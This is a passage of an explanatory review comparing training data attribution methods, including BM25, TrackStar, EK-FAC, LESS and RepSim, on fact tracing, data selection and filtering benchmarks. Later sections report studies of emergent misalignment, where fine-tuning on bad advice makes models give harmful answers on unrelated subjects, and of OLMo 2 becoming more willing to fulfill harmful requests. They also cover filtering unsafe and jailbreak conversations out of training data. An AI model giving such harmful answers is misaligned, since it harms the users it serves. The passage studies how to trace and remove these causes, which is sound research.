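There is a good reason to be suspicious of the tail-patch result. A training step on a passage z moves the parameters by about −η ∇L(z)/√V, where η is the step size. By the chain rule, the loss on the query q then changes by

−η ∇L(q) · ( ∇L(z) / √V )

This is a dot product of two gradients, which is nearly the same score TrackStar uses to rank the passages. Some of TrackStar's advantage therefore comes from how the test is designed, since TrackStar predicts the quantity being measured and BM25 does not.

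It can't be the whole explanation, because the version without R or unit length should then have done best on C4, and it did worst. That version's dot products come from compressed gradients, and compression adds errors that grow with a gradient's length. Passages with long gradients can therefore reach the top of the ranking by chance. The other corrections raised TrackStar's tail-patch score, which suggests that they mainly remove noise. They also steer TrackStar towards passages specific to the fact, but that might be expected to lower the score, since the test doesn't penalize a passage for changing the model's other answers.

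However, that lack of a penalty is a weakness in the test. If a passage made the model more likely to answer "United States" to every question about a country, it would get a good score for Carleton College, even though the model learned nothing about the college from it.

The test is also unrealistic because a single passage determines the whole step, while an average step in pretraining combined nearly 4,000 passages. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses a version closer to real training, in which a method's top 128 examples form one batch of the same size as in pretraining.

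The tail-patch test measures how one more training step on a passage changes an already trained model. It can't show whether the model would have learned the fact without that passage, for example from twenty similar ones. Retraining without the passage would answer that more useful question.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compared the retraining and tail-patch tests on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model small enough for them to retrain hundreds of times. They scored each method with Park and colleagues' retraining test, using random halves of the data. Methods with good retraining scores also had good tail-patch scores. RepSim was furthest from this trend, which Li and colleagues suspect is because it doesn't use gradients. The suspicion about BM25 therefore remains, since the tail-patch test was most reliable for comparing gradient methods with one another. On the retraining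 test, where a perfect score is 1, TrackStar reached 0.26 and RepSim 0.01. This suggests that TrackStar captures something about real training that similar activations don't, but the comparison didn't include BM25.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used BM25 in a retraining experiment in *Rewriting History*. They took questions that OLMo 2, an open model with published training data and saved checkpoints, had just learned to answer. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the documents that seemed relevant, and repeated that stretch of training. On science questions from the SciQ test, the 1-billion-parameter model got 90% right when training was repeated with no documents replaced. It got 48% right when they replaced the documents with high BM25 scores, and 59% when they replaced those that scored highly with DPR, a neural text-embedding method. Replacing BM25's documents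 had a larger effect than replacing DPR's in all six combinations of model and question set. The documents BM25 finds clearly affect what a model learns, but the experiment did not compare BM25 with a gradient method.

Their other experiment fits Chang and colleagues' account of partial matches. Removing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact left accuracy 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely. This second filter was crude, removing between 17% and 44% of the data, but the result does suggest that documents mentioning only one half of a fact contribute to learning it.

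Repeatedly retraining a model to measure the effect of removing documents takes too much compute at the scale of C4. For small training sets, the effect can be estimated almost exactly. *Small edits, large models* (2026) did this for a set of 72 documents using MAGIC, a method that works backwards through every step of a fine-tuning run. In all ten runs, MAGIC's predictions put the effects of leaving out groups of documents in exactly the right order.

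### A rival that works backwards

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the problem by asking how training the model on its own output would affect the training data. This works because the influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the query and the training document doesn't change the score.

Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains one ten steps towards the generated text and the other ten steps away from it. It then measures each training example's loss under both copies and ranks the examples by the size of the difference. It doesn't need a gradient for each training example, but it has to run both copies over the entire training set for every query, which Berdoz and colleagues say is impractical for large commercial models.

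They tested it on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. They scored it with a variant of the tail-patch test that takes one training step on the top ten examples together. The figures are average changes in the probability of the generated text, relative to its starting value.

| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |
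| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko embeddings | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Random examples | 8.8% | 50.0% |

Here BM25 easily beats TrackStar on a one-step test, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. Gradient methods evidently don't always win this kind of test, despite their built-in advantage. But this variant of the test counts a fall in probability as well as a rise, so an example that makes the text less likely also scores well. TrackStar is also barely better than chance, so it is doubtful that the method was working properly in this setting. Berdoz and colleagues left the queries out of R, but doing so made little difference to the tail-patch score in the original study.

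Retraining gives some support to DABGO's lead. Berdoz and colleagues removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retrained the Gutenberg model from scratch. Removing DABGO's examples raised the loss most, but they tested only four generated texts. The Gutenberg results also show a weakness of BM25. When the model imitates an author's style, the relevant passages may share few distinctive words with the output.

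### How far do the two rankings agree?

Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with EK-FAC without deciding in advance which documents were correct. They had six small models complete 100 prompts, such as "Renewable energy sources include", and used each prompt and its completion as a query. Both methods ranked the same 100,000 web documents, each cut to 300 tokens.

For the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared only 11% of their documents, though that is far more than the 0.1% expected by chance. The overlap varied widely between prompts. For a prompt about renewable energy, the top three documents were almost the same. The lists shared no documents for "If you look closely, you will notice", which has hardly any distinctive words for BM25 to match.

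The overlap was only 1% with plain gradients and 11% with EK-FAC's Hessian correction. The more compute-intensive estimate of influence therefore agreed more with word matching. One likely reason is that the Hessian correction gives less weight to what many documents have in common, much as IDF gives less weight to common words.

The agreement is also lopsided. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in EK-FAC's top 1,000, but only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. Based on this overlap, Anders and colleagues suggest having BM25 pick a shortlist for EK-FAC to rank, because EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt even on 16 GPUs. Scoring 1,000 documents instead of 100,000 would cut that to well under a minute.

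To test the idea, they measured how well each method could tell the other's top 100 documents from 100 random ones. The score is the probability that a method rates a top document above a random one, so guessing would score 0.5. EK-FAC scored 0.83 on BM25's documents, and BM25 scored 0.63 on EK-FAC's. They take the 0.83 as encouraging, but the 0.63 matters more for finding influential documents, because EK-FAC is never run on documents that BM25 leaves off the shortlist. Going by the 28% figure, a shortlist of 1,000 would lose nearly three quarters of EK-FAC's top 100. Finding those documents, which word matching misses, is the main reason to use EK-FAC.

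The comparison doesn't show which method is right when they disagree. It also used the same documents for all six models, regardless of what each had trained on, so some of the scores describe how a document would affect a model that may never have seen it.

### Word matching in daily use

The tool that the public can use to trace a model's output relies on word matching alone. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI that searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A TrackStar index of those documents would need around 750 terabytes at the size per document that Chang and colleagues used.

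OLMoTrace looks for stretches of the model's response that occur word for word in the training data. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can find a phrase quickly, much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average on a machine with no GPU.

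Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the results as causes of the response or as evidence for it. They tested relevance instead by having GPT-4o rate the documents from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50.

Exact matching also works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method, because each new name split the match into shorter pieces that occur in many unrelated programs.

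## Choosing and filtering training data: the DATE-LM benchmark

Developers can also use training data attribution to choose the examples that will most improve a model, or to find and remove examples that make it behave badly. *DATE-LM*, by Cathy Jiao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and two other universities, compares largely the same methods in both uses and in fact tracing. In each test, the researchers supply reference examples of the behavior they care about, and each method uses them to rank the training examples. RepSim here compares only each text's last-token activations. Gradient similarity is the cosine between two examples' gradients, with no Hessian.

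### Choosing data for pretraining

The pretraining test starts from a one-billion-parameter model after 10,000 or 30,000 steps of training. Each method picks 100,000 of a million web passages, and the researchers train the model on them for another 200 steps. The reference examples come from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The scores are average accuracies on seven other tests of knowledge and reasoning. The compute figures include the training.

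| Method | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| RepSim | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| Quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

At 30,000 steps, BM25 and gradient similarity have the same score, although gradient similarity takes 11 times the compute. Both are less than half a point above random selection. This gain is probably real, since repeating a run with a different seed changes the average by no more than 0.1, but it may be slightly inflated. The researchers added some randomness to every ranking to make the selections more varied, and the table shows each method at the best of four settings. With a bad setting, a method could do worse than random selection.

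Better estimates of influence would hardly have helped. Jiao and colleagues also measured each passage's influence directly, using a one-step test like the tail-patch test but with the loss on the reference examples. Selecting passages by this measure gave an average of 50.36, only 0.1 above BM25. The quality classifier, which rates how educational a passage is and ignores the reference examples, scored higher than both.

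### Choosing data for fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the usual aim is to pick examples that improve one particular skill. The best-known gradient method for this comes from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*. It works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and save a checkpoint after each of four passes. To save compute, LESS uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.
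2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the loss on the reference examples. For every candidate, compute the update that the optimizer would make after seeing it.
3. Shrink both to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
4. Take the cosine between them and add up the results over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate at each.

As in TrackStar, cosine similarity keeps examples with large gradients from dominating. Without it, LESS would favor short answers. In the original tests, training on the 5% of examples that LESS picked often produced a better model than training on the whole pool, and Xia and colleagues found no other method that worked consistently.

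In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. Their method, RDS+, is a variant of RepSim that averages the last layer's activations over all tokens, giving later tokens more weight. When they selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, RDS+ averaged 46.4 over seven tests, LESS 44.2 and random selection 42.2. Most of the gap between RDS+ and LESS comes from one coding test, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6. LESS did better on two of the other six tests. When the selection pool grew to the full 5.8 million examples, RDS+ rose to 50.5, while LESS needed too much compute for the researchers to run.

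*DATE-LM* repeats the comparison with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and again selects 10,000 examples from 200,000. The target skills are general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school math (GSM8K) and a mix of reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
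| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

RDS+ beats LESS on all three tests, though by only 0.1 on GSM8K. LESS and gradient similarity are both below the random average on every test. The three random selections differ by 1 to 1.5 points, so many of the differences in the table mean little. BM25, RDS+ and LESS are all within 0.6 points of random selection on GSM8K. None of the three clearly found useful examples there, so their near-tie doesn't show that word matching is as good as gradients at finding them.

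The result also depends on how a method's scores are used to select examples. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) used the same rule for every method, going through the reference examples in turn and taking the best remaining match for each. With this rule and Llama 2 7B, LESS did best on three of five tasks and RDS+ on one. *DATE-LM* instead selects the examples with the highest scores overall, as the original LESS paper did, and Nayak and colleagues found that this often made LESS perform worse. With another pool of examples, however, they found that RDS+ and an embedding baseline matched or beat LESS.

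They also sorted the candidates into ten groups by distance from the reference examples and trained a model on examples from each group. With LESS, the loss on the reference examples rose steadily with distance. With RDS+ and the embedding baseline, there was little or no such pattern. Gradients therefore contain information about the effect of training that the cheaper scores lack. But a lower loss didn't reliably lead to better answers. On four of the five tasks, training on the embedding baseline's closest group gave better results than training on LESS's closest group, despite a much higher loss.

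### Harmful examples and their look-alikes

For the filtering test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned models on the mixture. They repeated this with unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. Each method had 10 to 30 other unsafe conversations as reference examples. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe conversation ranks above every harmless one and about 0.01 for a random ranking. The researchers also tested safety classifiers, which judge a conversation's text without using the model under study.

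A second version of the test adds 66 to 121 look-alikes to the harmless data. These are conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. They resemble the unsafe conversations in subject and wording, but they teach the model the opposite behavior. A filter that removed them could make the model less safe. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three sources:

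| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Without look-alikes, RepSim was almost perfect and far ahead of the gradient methods. EK-FAC needed too much memory for a model of this size. RepSim's lead grew with model size, but on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model LESS was slightly ahead, 0.704 to 0.672.

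The look-alikes show that much of RepSim's success came from recognizing the subject. Given the number of refusals and harmful answers in the three datasets, a method that ranked every conversation with a harmful request first but couldn't tell the two apart would score about 0.45. RepSim scores only somewhat higher, and LESS scores lower. On JailbreakBench, LESS fell from 0.767 to 0.114, which suggests that it ranked many refusals above the harmful answers.

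WildGuard's score hardly changes because its developers trained it to judge whether an answer is harmful. Other classifiers can do worse, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored below 0.3 in both versions. A classifier can also find only the kinds of harm its developers had in mind, while an attribution method can in principle start from any behavior.

In practice that advantage may be hard to use, because an investigator who has only seen a model misbehave would be starting from the model's own unsafe answers. When the researchers replaced the reference examples with such answers, the gradient methods stopped working. On Pythia and JailbreakBench, the score for LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002, which is no better than chance.

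Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 conversations that each method ranked highest and retrained the models, but only for the version without look-alikes. GPT-4o rated the retrained models' answers for harm, and the table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that got the worst rating.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
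| RepSim's top 30 removed | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| WildGuard's top 30 removed | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| LESS's top 30 removed | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| No unsafe conversations at all | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS was much worse than RepSim at finding unsafe conversations, yet removing the conversations LESS flagged produced the safest model. This was true for all three models and all three datasets. The size of the benefit is much less certain. On ToxicChat, removing 30 conversations flagged by LESS appears to work better than removing all 97 unsafe ones, which is hard to believe. On JailbreakBench, removing the conversations RepSim flagged made the model more harmful, although nearly all of them must have been unsafe. Differences of about ten points may be noise, but LESS is unlikely to have come first in all nine comparisons by luck.

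### Facts with swapped answers

Jiao and colleagues thought that FTRACE, where BM25 did well, rewarded word overlap too much. For their own fact-tracing test, they chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", and replaced each with a wrong one in half of the training examples that contained it. In one altered example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. After training on such examples, a model may also give Canada as the place where Pietro Ferrero died. The task is to find the altered examples that led to that mistake.

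The question about Ferrero and the sentence about cheese share little except the word "Canada", which also appears in true statements about Canada. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that remained after retraining without a method's top ten examples per answer.

| Method | Recall@50 | MRR | Wrong answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
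| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27% |
| RepSim | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1% |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23% |

BM25, which matches words, finds only half as many of the altered examples as gradient similarity does. RepSim also uses no gradients, but it ties with gradient similarity on Recall@50 because it has access to the model's activations. The tie holds only for this model. On Pythia, RepSim scored 0.376 and gradient similarity 0.493.

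Gradient similarity and RepSim found equally many altered examples in their top 50, but retraining showed that gradient similarity's top ten mattered far more to the model. Only 1% of the wrong answers remained after removing them, compared with 20% after removing RepSim's. No control run removed random examples. This weakens the evidence that each method's choices mattered, because the test questions were ones that the original model had answered wrongly five times out of five, and any retrained model might get some of them right by chance. However, chance doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

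On FTRACE with Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 had an MRR of 0.850 and LESS only 0.010. Yet in a retraining test, the model got fewer facts right without LESS's top ten examples (29%) than without BM25's (39%).

### Tracing misaligned behavior

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. Word matching seems poorly suited to finding the training examples responsible, because a harmful answer about revenge may share no distinctive words with the medical advice that led to it. Studies of emergent misalignment have mostly compared gradient methods with probes and classifiers, and have left out BM25.

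Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that ordinary influence functions have a similar weakness, because they start from particular outputs. One of their test answers recommended violent revenge but also mentioned privacy and free-speech law. The influence function pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief. Their alternative starts from a concept vector v, a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". It asks how a training example z affects the activation a along that direction:

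concept influence = ∇(v · a(query))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This takes as much compute as an ordinary influence function. But if we drop the Hessian and the terms that connect activations to parameters, and then replace the remaining gradient with a difference in activations, we get a much cheaper score, Projection Difference:

v · ( a(training answer) − a(model's own answer) )

It measures how much more "evil" the training answer looks than the answer the model would have given anyway. Vector Filter takes even less compute because it leaves out the model's own answer and keeps only v · a(training answer). Kowal and colleagues describe both as approximations of concept influence, but the approximations discard so much that only experiments can show whether the scores are any good.

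Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, and about 1,160 with either gradient method, excluding the time to compute the Hessian. The researchers then removed high-scoring or low-scoring examples from four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering by concept influence changed the model's "evil" score the most on all four. The two faster methods beat ordinary influence functions on political opinions and medical advice, where the bad answers look malicious. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on math problems with wrong solutions, which don't look evil even if training on many of them has a bad effect on the model.

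The scores that take less compute do better in other results. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the vector-based methods. Vector Filter also did best on OASST1, a real collection of conversations with assistants. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for training on all of them. The instruction-following score was 67 in both cases. Both "evil" scores are very low on a scale of 0 to 100, so there was little harm to prevent.

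Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tests a similar method on a problem that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B became more willing to fulfill harmful requests after a stage of training on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but only when a request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between answers the model gave before this stage and answers it gave afterward. Then they looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing the 30,000 pairs that matched this direction best and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than with LESS or a language-model judge. The other two methods did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried.

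Ranking the data took 12 GPU-hours with the probe and 128 with LESS, but the 12 hours don't include building the probe. To build it, Goodfire sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from each of the two versions of the model. Another language model then scored all 3.2 million answers. The probe takes little compute to reuse, but it may not have saved compute overall for a single investigation.

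*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used SAE feature activations to trace misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient methods with a text classifier. It seems to continue *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, a 2025 conference submission that *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists as withdrawn. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and the model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of their test questions. They tried various ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

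| Method | Highest-scoring fifth removed | Lowest-scoring fifth removed |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | about 40% | almost 55% |
| WildGuard | no significant change | about 47% |

Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the Hessian added little. All the examples were bad advice, so WildGuard had the hard task of ranking degrees of harm instead of separating harmful from harmless. When Paulo and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard rated a bad example above a good one with probability 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Even so, filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate slightly more.

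A better text-based score might close some of this gap. The examples with the highest EK-FAC influence scores are often absurd, such as advice to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest-scoring examples is a suggestion that an experienced engineer take a beginner's course. The researchers had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, overconfidence and three other qualities. The ratings for wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by the ratings worked less well than selecting it with EK-FAC. The researchers did not test RepSim or an embedding baseline.

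Any score based only on text is also limited here because it is the same for every model, but the most influential examples differ between models. On the career and education datasets, some pairs of models produced negatively correlated influence rankings, while rankings from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked worse than using OLMo's own.

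## Tests that control word overlap: where word matching wins and where it fails

BM25 beat the gradient methods on FTRACE-TREx and C4 but lost to them on *DATE-LM*'s swapped answers. These benchmarks use different texts, queries and models, so comparing them can't show which difference reversed the result. Three studies from 2026 get closer to an answer by inventing or filtering the training data to control which words a query shares with its evidence.

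### Invented functions and routing rules

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on made-up facts. In one task, each fact is about an invented function that returns the same value whatever number goes in. For example, f2 always returns v2. The researchers added the names of the functions and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so the model couldn't have learned meanings for them in earlier training.

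Another language model wrote the training documents, which are about 140 words each and include tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test queries all have the form "The output of f2(67) is". The training documents about f2 never contain the phrase "the output of" or a number between 1 and 100, so they share little with the query except the function's name.

The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. Separately, they could add one lexical distractor per supporting document. A distractor for f2 is a single line such as "The output of g2(41) is v2". It copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but is about a different function.

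In the other task, each fact is a rule that sorts one kind of object into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Suitcases with a red strap might go to Birch and all other suitcases to Cedar, whether or not they are torn, locked or heavy. A training document states the rule and gives eight worked cases. The query uses a word the documents avoid, such as "valise", and a combination of properties not found in any of the cases. This task has no distractors, because each rule has its own set of property words and the researchers found convincing distractors hard to write.

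The main tests used 50 facts. The score is the share of a fact's N supporting documents that rank in the top N, so a random ranking scores about 0.02, or 0.01 when distractors are added.

TRAK's score fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, while BM25 scored 1.00 throughout. With distractors added, TRAK scored almost zero regardless of the number of documents, while BM25 still averaged 0.96. On the routing rules, BM25 scored 1.00 and no gradient method scored above 0.32.

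BM25 does so well because the function's name is a rare word. With 50 documents per function and an equal number of distractors, the collection has 5,000 documents, and "f2" occurs in only 50 of them. By the IDF formula given earlier, its weight is ln(1 + 4950.5/50.5), or 4.6. The word "output" occurs in all 2,500 distractors, so its weight is at most 0.7. A distractor can therefore match nearly all the other words in the query and still rank below a document that names the function several times. (A distractor that happens to use the query's number also shares a rare word with it, which may be why BM25's score isn't quite perfect.)

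TRAK's sharp drop is harder to interpret. The version above compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.51, so much of the drop comes from compression. Adding documents also reduced how often the model saw each one. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50. A document that the model has seen 200 times may be easier to trace.

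### Evidence lost among other tokens

Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' trouble to how they score a whole document. A document's gradient is normally the average of its tokens' gradients, so its influence score is an average too. Only a few tokens state the fact, and the others mostly add noise, a problem the researchers call dilution.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, makes dilution worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p. The log-odds loss is −ln(p/(1 − p)), and its slope is −1/(p(1 − p)). Dividing one slope by the other gives

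cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

After fine-tuning, the model predicts the answer token in a supporting document almost perfectly, so the token adds little to the cross-entropy gradient, even though it states the fact. When the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, its cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth of its log-odds gradient.

This factor is also involved in the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected in 2022, but it matters more in the documents than in the query. If the answer is a single token and the method uses one checkpoint, the query's factor multiplies every document's score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking. Each token in a document has its own factor, and these factors determine which tokens dominate the score.

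Suppose a document has 200 tokens, and the model gives the answer token a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.5. Suppose also that under the log-odds loss, the answer token contributes 10 to the score and each of the other 199 tokens contributes 1 or −1 at random. Under cross-entropy, the answer token contributes only 0.1, while the random contributions typically add up to about 7 in either direction. Switching to log-odds raises the answer token's contribution to 10, but it also doubles the random total to about 14, which can still outweigh the answer token's contribution.

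If we keep only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the supporting document averages (10 + 9)/10 = 1.9 with log-odds, while a document without the evidence averages 1. With cross-entropy, keeping the top ten wouldn't help in this example, because the answer token wouldn't be among them.

Yu and colleagues propose a fix that keeps only the top ten tokens and replaces cross-entropy with log-odds. In one test with distractors, the plain dot product of gradients scored 0.01. Keeping the top ten tokens alone raised the score to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. For one routing rule, switching to log-odds alone moved a supporting document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. The document's highest-scoring tokens changed from names of objects to mostly "Cedar" and "Birch".

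The researchers could apply both changes to six methods, whose average gains ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product. The table shows whether that was enough to pass BM25. It gives scores before and after the repair, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. For TRAK, the repair is only the change of loss, because this version has no scores for single tokens.

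| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The best repaired methods tie with BM25 on plain functions and beat it only when there are distractors. Their lead is small on average but reaches 11 points with 50 documents per function, where BM25 scores 0.89. On routing rules, the best repaired method finds about half of what BM25 finds. The repaired methods also take far more compute. With 5,000 documents, the job that produced the EK-FAC and dot-product scores ran for 39 hours on one GPU, while BM25 needs about six seconds on an ordinary CPU.

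The routing result may be a little unfair to the gradient methods. All 50 rules use the same two queues, so a document about fruit may help the model learn to answer "Cedar" or "Birch" to a question about luggage. CATT counts such a document as a mistake, even if it influenced the answer.

Besides resistance to similar wording, the distractors test how a method handles short texts and texts the model fits poorly. They are about 12 tokens long, compared with about 240 for a supporting document, and averaging over tokens favors short texts. Summing EK-FAC's token scores instead of averaging them raised its score with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44, still with cross-entropy. TRAK has a different problem. It multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, to bring its results closer to cross-entropy. The model had nearly memorized the supporting documents but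 fitted the distractors poorly, so this factor was about 20 to 30 times as large for a distractor. TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

The repair also works outside CATT. In the FTRACE-TREx retraining test, deleting the training examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy by 40 points with the repair, compared with 8 without it. For the dot product, the drop grew from 7 points to 23. EK-FAC with both changes produced a drop of 46 points, compared with 15 for BM25. Most of the benefit came from the log-odds loss, and keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference.

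The repaired methods are far better than BM25 at finding influential documents in FTRACE-TREx, although they rarely beat it at finding supporting documents in CATT. Some of the influence of the documents they select in FTRACE-TREx isn't specific to the fact in question. Deleting those documents also lowered accuracy on other facts about the same relations by 8 to 15 points, compared with about 2 points for the documents BM25 selected.

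### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

CATT assumes the model learned each invented fact from the documents that state it. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this kind of assumption by training small GPT-2-style models twice, once on a full corpus and once on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They tested attribution only on items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

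The check mattered, especially for facts. The full model trained on Wikipedia had learned 659 of the facts with enough support in the corpus. The researchers removed every sentence that named both halves of a learned fact and, for less common names, every sentence that named either half. A model trained on the remaining text still got 398 of the 659 right. The test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes pick the right answer without knowing the fact, but many of these answers evidently didn't depend on the removed sentences. The attribution test used the other 261 facts.

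Each grammatical test item is a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For facts, the incorrect sentence has a wrong answer. To isolate the difference between the two, the researchers ranked each training sentence z by

contrast(z) = score(z, correct sentence) − score(z, incorrect sentence)

They compared BM25 with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC. For the models trained on the most text, the table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the pattern or stated both halves of the fact. Where the paper gives no exact figure for BM25, the table shows only how its result compares.

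| What the researchers removed | Example pair | Best gradient method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30% | 100% |
| Questions with a wh-word and its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 50% | about equal |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 51% | lower |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | lower |
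| Facts | Paris is in France / Germany | 35% or 26%, depending on the corpus | lower |

K-FAC was the best gradient method for all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was best for facts.

BM25's results follow almost entirely from the subtraction. A BM25 score is a sum over the words of the query, so any word that both sentences contain cancels out. For the reflexive pair, this leaves the score for "himself" minus the score for "herself", and every sentence near the top of the ranking contains "himself". The researchers had also identified reflexive sentences by looking for these pronouns, so BM25 was bound to get a perfect score.

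The near-tie on wh-questions is even less informative. The two sentences in the example contain the same words in a different order. BM25 ignores word order, so it gives every training sentence a contrast of zero, and the ranking depends only on how the software breaks ties.

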